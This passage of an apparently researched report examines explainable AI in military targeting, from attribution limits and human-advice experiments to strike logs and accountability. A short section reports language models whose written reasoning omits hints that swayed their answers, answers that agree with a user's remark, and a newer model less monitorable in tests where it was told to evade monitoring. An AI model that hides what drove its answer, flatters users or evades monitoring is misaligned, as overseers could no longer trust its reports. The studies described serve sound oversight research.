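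Mathematical results also show that these methods have limits. Many of them are "complete", meaning the amounts they assign to the parts add up to the difference between this truck's score and a baseline score. Suppose the score depends only on the length of the load. The baseline, a truck with no load, scores 0.10, and this truck, with a 6-metre load, scores 0.90. Every complete method then assigns 0.80 to length, whether the model's score is still rising at 6 metres or peaked at 5 and is now falling. The explanation therefore doesn't show whether a slightly longer load would raise or lower the score.

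*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The proof covers methods that are complete and that, when a model simply adds up separate effects, treat each feature as if it stood alone. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, a common method for data in tables. For models as flexible as neural networks, users can't in general rely on these methods to do better than guessing about how changing the input would affect the output. This is a worst-case result, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. To find out whether the truck software relies on dirt roads, testers could put the same trucks on dirt and on asphalt in several hundred pictures and compare the scores. The edited pictures would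 have to look natural to avoid the problem of the black patches.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof relies only on the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose long loads and extra axles nearly always occur together in the training pictures. The model may rely more on the load after one round of training and more on the axles after the next, with no change in accuracy. A faithful ranking would have to change too, so it couldn't be stable. If the model is updated often, the officer might see a different reason for the same label every month.

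### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test written reasoning with hints. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

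*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose trained parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. When a hint influenced the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was 53.9 per cent. If an officer tells such a model that the truck looks like a launcher, its summary may agree because of the remark but cite only the radar track. The officer may then mistake the summary for independent confirmation.

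The rates depend partly on who or what judges the reasoning. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. That is enough to cast doubt on small differences between models, but not on a gap of 50 points.

It also matters which text the officer sees, because many of these models produce a long working text and then a short answer for the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the working texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which analyses the same experiment, found that the two texts diverged in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the model with the highest rate in Young's results, they diverged in 92.5 per cent. An officer who reads only its short answer would miss most of what made its reasoning look faithful.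 The analysis counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, so it may include some that the model would have given without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test itself. ("Chain of thought" is the usual term for written reasoning.) It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, for instance when checking its answer at the end. Its experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could affect the answer without appearing in the text by slightly biasing many steps that each look reasonable. To investigate this, researchers stop the reasoning at different points, let the model continue many times from each, and see how the mix of final answers changes. In the truck case, they could remove the sentence about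 the radar track and see how often the model still concluded "launcher".

This criticism makes low rates less alarming, but it doesn't help the officer much. The officer needs to know about a remark that biased every step, even if the steps are an accurate record. Written reasoning can still be useful as a warning. A paragraph that relies on a withdrawn report gives the officer a good reason to stop, but the absence of visible faults is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is sound.

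Newer models aren't necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra had lower "monitorability" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that observers were less able to detect problems in its behaviour from its reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts feared a trend towards models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

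### DARPA's programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The aim was to produce models that were easier to understand but still performed well, and explanations that would help users trust a system to the right degree. The announcement included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on any data and that its axes have no units.

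In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues, who had managed or evaluated the programme, concluded that no solution was universal because different users need different explanations. They also reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but this preference is not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks DARPA and much of the field started from the wrong assumption. She argues that people should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions from the start, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

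She first argues that readable models take more expert time and computing to build, but that when the stakes are high, the harm from a flawed model outweighs this extra effort. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, whereas in a high-stakes decision even one false positive may be too many. The premise that the stakes are high is easy to accept for software that picks out trucks for attack.

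She then argues that an after-the-fact explanation, meaning a second, simpler model that imitates the first, must be wrong somewhere. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the user can't tell which those are. This is a good argument against imitations, but a counterfactual such as "Without the cylinder, the label would change" doesn't imitate the whole model. It makes a claim about one truck, which can be entirely true.

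Rudin also objects to explanations that are true but leave out too much. In her example, the heat map explaining why a picture shows a Siberian husky is almost the same as the one explaining why it shows a flute. The map shows which part of the picture the network relies on, but not how the network uses it. Heat maps for "missile launcher" and "pipe truck" could likewise both highlight the cylinder, and the officer needs to know what separates the two.

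Rudin's most disputed premise is that readable models are usually about as accurate as unreadable ones. Her best-known evidence is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy didn't make COMPAS more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy.

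Rudin's other cases are better evidence on complexity. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models did just as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another on the same data, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. She also expects readable models to exist more generally, because a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one.

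A difference of one percentage point can still matter when targets are rare. On the village road, lowering the software's specificity from 95 to 94 per cent would add 99 false alarms for every 10,000 trucks. But engineers who could read the model might notice its mistake about pipes and remove many more false alarms than that.

The usual reply to Rudin is that her evidence comes from tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and debt, whereas a pixel or word means little by itself. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images and that nobody has a clear definition of a readable image model. She proposes a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to choose a label. She reports that such networks have so far been about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The officer could see that this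 cylinder resembles that launch tube, and the resemblance really would have produced the label. But a neural network still calculates the similarity, and the officer couldn't tell whether the two matched because of their fittings or because both are long.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes another image model with a built-in heat map. The map changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's learned numbers, so it passes Adebayo and colleagues' check, though that check is only a minimum requirement. The reply is even stronger for language, because nobody has published a readable model that can summarise a dozen intelligence reports as well as a large language model.

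Rudin's argument therefore applies more to a system that rates people from records, as Lavender reportedly did, than to a camera that classifies trucks. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require suppliers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. For the truck software, a commander could see from the report how many extra false alarms a readable model would cause. Suppliers would have to try building such a model to measure its accuracy.

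### Explanations from an interested party

Even an explanation method that works well in a laboratory may fail when the person using it has something to hide. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants to improve the system, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining to a customer why it refused a loan. The bank can choose among many plausible explanations and, without lying, give the one that is hardest to contest.

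A single decision can have many different explanations. Four standard explanation methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction for the same person. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

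SHAP explains a case by comparing it with a reference set of other cases, so the explanation also depends on which cases are in that set. In one constructed example, changing the reference set moved nearly all the credit from one feature to another. If an armed force compares the truck with all the vehicles in the district, its long load stands out, but if it compares the truck only with other long trucks, the explanation will have to be based on something else.

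After a strike on the farmer's truck, the armed force would be in the bank's position. It might announce that the software would have labelled the truck differently if the load had been a metre shorter, which sounds like a reasonable mistake. It might also be true that the label would have changed if the truck had been on asphalt, which would suggest that the software was treating being on a dirt road as a sign of a target. Both statements could pass every test of faithfulness, and the force could choose to publish only the first.

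Bordt and colleagues studied data in tables, not pictures or reports, but engineers also have to choose between methods and settings for heat maps. Even with access to the source code, an examiner couldn't check the official explanation against a single correct one, because none exists. Readable models should leave less room for this kind of selection, though Bordt and colleagues knew of no research testing such models in adversarial settings.

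They advise an examiner who can query the system to ignore the explanations supplied and test its decisions directly. In the truck case, an investigator would run the original picture through the version of the model used that day, then run altered copies that show a shorter load, a different road or no tarpaulin.

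## Whether confidence scores and explanations improve human decisions

An investigator can spend weeks testing the software on altered copies of a picture, but the officer has two minutes and a single screen. Most policy on decision-support systems assumes that a person who sees a confidence score and an explanation will notice when the software is wrong and overrule it. For this to work, the score or explanation must make the person doubt wrong labels more than right ones, and the person needs some way to reach a better answer. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on civilians doing harmless tasks.

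### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each stranger, such as age and occupation, and made their own guess. They then chose whether to keep it or use a model's guess. Half of the participants also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

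The scores affected trust as intended. When the model's confidence was above 80 per cent, participants who could see the score used its answer significantly more often than those who couldn't. Participants without scores relied on the model about equally whatever its confidence.

But the final decisions were no more accurate. Working alone, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. A low score was therefore a reason for participants to rely on their own judgement in cases where that judgement was also poor. Similarly, if software can't distinguish a launch tube from a pipe at dusk, an officer watching the same video probably can't either. The score is more useful if the officer can then get information that the software lacks, such as a report from a unit beside the road.

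Zhang and colleagues tried to test this by hiding marital status from the model and telling participants that they had information it lacked. This made no clear difference to how much participants trusted the model or how accurate they were. But the test was weak, because losing marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Explanations

Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

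On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the software 84 per cent. People who saw the software's answer and its confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different. In all three tasks, adding explanations, even ones a researcher wrote by hand, didn't make people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence score alone. But every group that saw the software's answer also saw a confidence score, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the score.

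On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the software's answer made people more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they were more accurate when the software was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These opposite effects were not visible in the overall result.

Explanations can raise officers' overall accuracy and still lead them to approve more wrong strikes, as an invented example shows. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as launchers, but 20 are ordinary trucks. Officers who see only a score approve strikes on 64 launchers and 10 trucks. Counting the trucks they reject, they decide correctly 74 times. Officers who also see an explanation approve strikes on 72 launchers and 14 trucks, and decide correctly 78 times. Testers could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy from 74 to 78 per cent, even though officers approved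 strikes on four more trucks. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the net harm roughly doubles, from 26 to 54 times the benefit of one right strike. Testers therefore need to report separately how many of the software's errors people accept.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who received AI advice became slightly more confident in their decisions. The experiment found no evidence that adding explanations to the advice increased their confidence further.

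Experiments in medicine provide more evidence about trained professionals. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time without AI, 87.7 per cent with its predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw heat maps. The increase from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other kinds, but they were not medical experts.

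*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but the AI's advice was correct in every case in the experiment. Explanations that only made people more likely to follow advice would also have raised accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this more directly in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden, severe breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia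 in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been chance.

The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, and for the biased models they highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. Doctors could have noticed this and rejected the advice, but most of the harm remained. Even a faithful explanation can expose an error only to someone who recognises it, and an officer who sees a heat map centred on the dirt road instead of the truck might also miss the error.

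### Advice in simulated military decisions

People can also err by rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured both this and automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that was right or wrong at random, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Automation bias was worst among people who knew a little about AI, rather than those who knew nothing or a great deal.

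Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of the advice they received and the civilians after 23 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives these rates as 6.5 and 11.6 per cent.) On the easier aircraft, where a careful look could settle the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

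They think military education may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to change their answers, and the switching rates don't adjust for this difference. The cadets also had little at stake beyond a small course bonus, so the experiment can't show how officers behave in combat.

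The cadets switched after 8.5 per cent of the advice when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they heard that testing was still under way. The matched civilians showed almost no difference. A commander would want officers to consider test evidence, but the advice in this study was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets switched more often for advice that was no better. A supplier's vague assurance might have the same effect on an officer.

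*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred to the AI much more often. The researchers ran two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember its symbol, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

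The robot said that it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. Most of the robot's objections were mistaken, because it made them at random and participants were usually right at first. Participants who changed their answers had initially been less confident than those who kept them. Making the robot look and talk more like a person increased its influence only slightly.

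The participants were not military personnel, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real target identification. The switching rates also can't be compared directly with the cadets', which include rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Much of the gap probably arose because participants could check the easier aircraft against a guide, whereas those in the drone simulation had only a weak memory of a symbol that was no longer visible. An officer looking at a picture of a tarpaulin is more like the participants in the drone simulation, because looking again won't reveal what is underneath.

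Participants in a field study of military ethical decisions seemed much more sceptical of machines. *Robots in the moral loop* reports that many people who received a robot's advice doubted its understanding of morality, and that none of them mentioned following it blindly. One said that the computer program "only sees the end goal". But participants were describing their own reasoning, and people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. They may also distrust a machine's judgement about whether a strike is right, yet believe it when it labels a truck as a launcher.

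### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

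A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence published a summary in 2004. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight towards them. The software's criteria for this label were broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. Their battery's main communications equipment was still on its way to the region, so they had limited information from other radars. They fired in what they believed was self-defence.

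The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Puscas says that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, a figure that may cover only the last part of an engagement. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. But waiting seemed dangerous to the crew, who believed a missile was about to hit them. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat, not the threats they would face in Iraq or the signs of a false alarm.

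In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. The panel also described a severe base-rate problem, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to endanger a friendly aircraft eventually. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

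Puscas adds that the displays were confusing and sometimes wrong. She cites an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, who concluded that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is poorly trained. The operators could legally and physically stop an engagement, but they lacked the information and training to know when they should.

Another case suggests that teaching crews to distrust software wouldn't solve the problem. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Puscas attributes this to a badly designed display and too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The accounts disagree about what the system reported, but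 in both the crew misidentified the aircraft.

### Displays, checks and training

Both experiments with confidence scores used calibrated ones. Zhang and colleagues checked their model before using it, and Bansal and colleagues corrected poorly calibrated scores, so their results don't support showing officers raw scores. Participants in the income experiment relied on the model more when its score was high. If cloud or camouflage makes the software wrong but leaves its score high, an officer who responds the same way will approve more mistakes. This is another reason to replace the score with a warning in conditions where nobody has tested it.

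Another proposal is to make people reach their own judgement before they see the software's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced excessive trust. However, participants in their drone simulation had already given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first seems to do little to prevent excessive trust if the person cannot check that answer.

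Recording the officer's judgment before the software shows its label would at least reveal when the two disagree. If the officer has recorded "probably pipes" and the software then labels the object "missile launcher", a rule could require the officer to get information from a new source before firing, instead of choosing between the two. A second person who hasn't seen the label could also examine the video.

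The officer's first judgement may become less independent over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people relied too much on a biased system while sorting images. In the third, people who had worked with the system kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away, and showed no sign of improving over successive trials. An officer who has used the truck software for months may therefore have learned to mistake pipes for launchers. Armed forces could check for this by occasionally testing officers without the software.

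*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* describes a scenario in which a submarine's display pairs confidence scores with explanations. When the software can't classify a vessel, the officer can click on the warning to see two heat maps, one showing what made the vessel look military and the other what made it look civilian. The "military" map highlights an object at the front of the boat. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon and dives to avoid a collision.

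The designers applied existing methods to one photograph of a whaling ship, chosen for the purpose. The software gave 28 per cent to "training ship", which they treated as a fairly civilian class, and 20 per cent to "patrol boat". The "military" map highlighted the harpoon. But the white paper reports no test of the display with users. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar idea on reviews, highlighting words that supported each answer when the software's confidence was low. People relied on the software less in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

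The most promising feature of the naval design is that it directs the officer to something they can check. A close-up of the harpoon provides new evidence, whereas a red patch over a tarpaulin would show the truck officer only which part of the image the software had used. The truck display could instead suggest a camera angle that would show the end of the load.

Training could prepare officers for mistakes they rarely see in daily work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently highly accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If the truck software mislabels one alert in 100 and an officer sees ten alerts a week, the officer will see a mistake about once every ten weeks, and may never learn that it was one. Instructors can put many such mistakes into a single exercise, including covered pipes at dusk and wrong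 labels with high confidence scores. They also need developers to disclose where the software fails. One of the experts Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to emphasise where a system works best.

### Approval under time pressure

Even a well-trained officer gets tired. Puscas reports that people can't stay constantly alert while supervising a machine, and that they make more errors the longer they do repetitive work. This is a good reason to limit how many strike decisions one person makes in an hour, although none of the experiments described here tested such a limit.

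Multiplying the number of alerts by the time each check takes shows whether the workload leaves room for proper checks. An officer who spends two minutes on each alert can decide on 30 an hour without a break. If a second pass with the camera and a radio call take ten minutes, the maximum is six. A commander who expects 30 decisions an hour is therefore ruling out the second check for most trucks. At the 20 seconds per person that one officer reported for Lavender, the rate would be 180 an hour.

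Militaries value these systems partly because they reduce the time and staff needed for targeting. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the software reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that had taken hours or days to get. Much of the saving may have come from faster searches and less paperwork, which would leave more time for checking, but a team of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

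Military Times reported that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise an error and intervene before it caused harm. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

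The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. An American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software that labelled them "armed" would have been right, but an officer could not have learned from the label why they were shooting. One good decision doesn't show that people usually judge such situations well. Ellison could also see the man's face, which an officer watching drone video might not be able to do.

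Other witnesses focused less on speed. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for specialised training for users of targeting and intelligence systems. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that AI can also help people verify intelligence and detect changes in images. For example, software could use part of the time it saves to look for evidence that the truck is not a launcher.

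Mysyshyn said that testing should include realistic time pressure and examine whether operators can interrupt the system. An armed force could run such a test with its own officers and the display it intends to use. It would mix known errors into a normal shift's alerts, allow two minutes for each alert, and count how many errors the officers approved. It could then repeat the test without the confidence score, without the explanation and with fewer alerts per hour. The results would also give safety assessors a figure they now lack for checking a supplier's claim that an officer will catch the software's mistakes.

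## Records, investigation and public disclosure after a death

Suppose the officer approves the strike and the truck turns out to have carried irrigation pipes. An investigator has to find out whether the model was wrong, whether the officer could have noticed, and whether people made earlier choices that left the officer little chance to do so. Memories of a two-minute decision are unreliable, so the investigation depends on traceability. States are still disputing that word's place in any new rules.

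### What a log of the strike must hold

| Record | What an investigator could establish from it |
|---|---|
| The original video, sensor readings and reports, with the time and origin of each | What anyone could have known before the strike, and whether two reports had a single source |
| The target file, if there was one, with the date of each entry and of the last check | Whether people relied on facts that were out of date |
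| The exact model version and its settings | Whether testers had approved that version, and whether it gives the same output again |
| The score for every label, and every check the software ran | Whether "pipe truck" was a close second, and whether the software looked for signs of an unfamiliar image |
| The alert threshold in force, who set it and when | Whether someone had lowered it, and on what authority |
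| A recording of the screen | Whether the officer could see the doubts that the software had calculated |
| The officer's actions, with times | Whether the officer looked again, and for how long |
| Who approved the strike, on what grounds and under what orders | Whose judgement a court or commander should examine |
| What anyone found at the site afterwards | Whether the label was right |

In a hypothetical log, the software gives a truck a confidence score of 0.92 at 17:42:05, above the threshold of 0.80. The screen shows the label and the score. The officer switches to a second camera view at 17:43:10 and approves the strike at 17:43:55. An investigator can tell from the log that the officer took 110 seconds and checked a second view, but not whether the officer considered that the truck might be carrying pipes.

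The investigator then runs the stored video through the stored model. If the score is 0.92 again, the investigator can begin experimenting with altered copies of the picture. If the armed force has kept only its current model, which gives the truck 0.40, the investigator might wrongly conclude that the software never made the mistake. A language model can produce a different summary each time it is given the same question, so the log has to include the summary the officer actually read, along with the question and the documents the model retrieved.

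Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist who testified to Congress in September, warned that small changes in the input can substantially change a statistical system's output. A compressed copy of a video might therefore get a different score from the original, which is a good reason to keep the original.

The armed force must also be able to show that nobody has edited the log. Software can calculate a short code from each entry, called a hash, and store it in the next entry. If someone later changes a recorded threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, the hashes no longer match. A force that controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so an outside body should receive the latest hash at regular intervals. This exposes later tampering, but not an entry that was false when it was made.

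Storage is a minor obstacle. Two minutes of video at 5 megabits per second take up 75 megabytes, so the video for 1,000 strikes would fit on an ordinary memory card. Preserving the log is harder when an autonomous weapon destroys itself on impact, because it has to transmit the log first and the enemy may be jamming its signals.

A force should also keep logs of strikes it considers successful and alerts officers rejected. An investigator who sees only the case of the farmer's truck can't tell whether the software made one mistake or a hundred. At the same hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent the Pentagon collects data and verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

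### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone would be to blame for a death caused by an AI system, even if the system's log were perfect. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in general in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a version of it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. It is fair to blame people for a death only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
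2. A learning system derives its own rules, so neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control a particular output.
3. Nobody can meaningfully blame or punish the machine itself.
4. So when such an output wrongly kills someone, nobody is to blame.

Sparrow adds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for each wrongful death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He argues that programmers who warned that the system could attack the wrong targets have done what they could. A commander who uses it anyway accepts a risk, but Sparrow thinks blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon chooses more for itself. He had in mind machines far more independent than the truck software.

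The claim about foresight is the weakest step in the argument. Testers could foresee that the software would mislabel some pipe trucks at dusk, even though nobody could foresee that it would mislabel this one at 17:42. People blame a driver who speeds past a school even if the driver could not have predicted which child would step out. A commander who deploys an untested system is at fault in the same way, and so is an engineer who knows that the training pictures included no pipe trucks and tells nobody.

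This reply doesn't cover every death. Perhaps nobody is to blame if the testers do their work properly, the officer takes every feasible precaution, and the software still makes its one error in 10,000. But the same is true when a fin breaks on a well-made bomb and the bomb lands on a farmhouse. A defender of Sparrow could say that the bomb malfunctioned whereas the software made a choice, but that difference matters less if both errors happen at a rate that someone measured and accepted beforehand.

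Command responsibility, which lawyers often cite in answer to the argument, fits the truck case badly. The doctrine makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software can't commit a crime, and if the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. A prosecutor would do better to examine the commander's own decisions, such as allowing strikes at dusk after reading a test report that advised against them.

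Under Additional Protocol I and customary law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war, even if no court could convict any individual. If the strike was unlawful, the state may owe the farmer's family compensation. But it can pay without anyone finding out who is to blame, which was Sparrow's question.

Explanations and tests can show that an output was foreseeable if they come early enough. Once testers learn that the model treats dirt roads as a sign of a launcher, errors on dirt roads are foreseeable to everyone who receives the finding. An explanation produced after the strike isn't enough by itself, because blame depends on what people knew, or should have known, at the time. An investigator can use the log and the test records to establish who had received the finding. The investigator can also use the log to rebut the claim that nobody had control, by identifying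 who set the threshold and who allowed only two minutes. None of this evidence creates fault where everyone acted reasonably.

*'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, proposes making this kind of understanding a legal duty. It treats explicability, meaning how intelligible a technology's inner workings are, as a basic ethical principle. It notes that civilian law already imposes such duties, both on systems and on those who must respond to people harmed by automated processing. A similar duty for autonomous weapons would prohibit systems whose workings nobody can effectively understand or explain. It would also give reviewers of new weapons something to examine and help courts judge how people used the weapons that remained legal.

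The proposal is strongest as a condition for approving a weapon, when an explanation can still prevent deaths. But it is hard to decide how much understanding is enough. An image model could produce a heat map for every label and still be opaque, and an armed force can choose the most flattering of several true explanations. A usable version of the duty would let an investigator query the model as well as read the official account of it. A strike in Iran suggests that the duty would also have to cover the data and the people around the model.

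### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) attributes the strike to two American Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper that some staff knew within hours that the strike was American. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the region, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

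Sources disagree on the death toll. According to Shalev, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported a higher total of 168, and one of the United Nations' independent rights experts put it at at least 175, according to a UN transcript. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives 168 students and 14 teachers, so 168 is the total in some accounts and the number of students alone in others.

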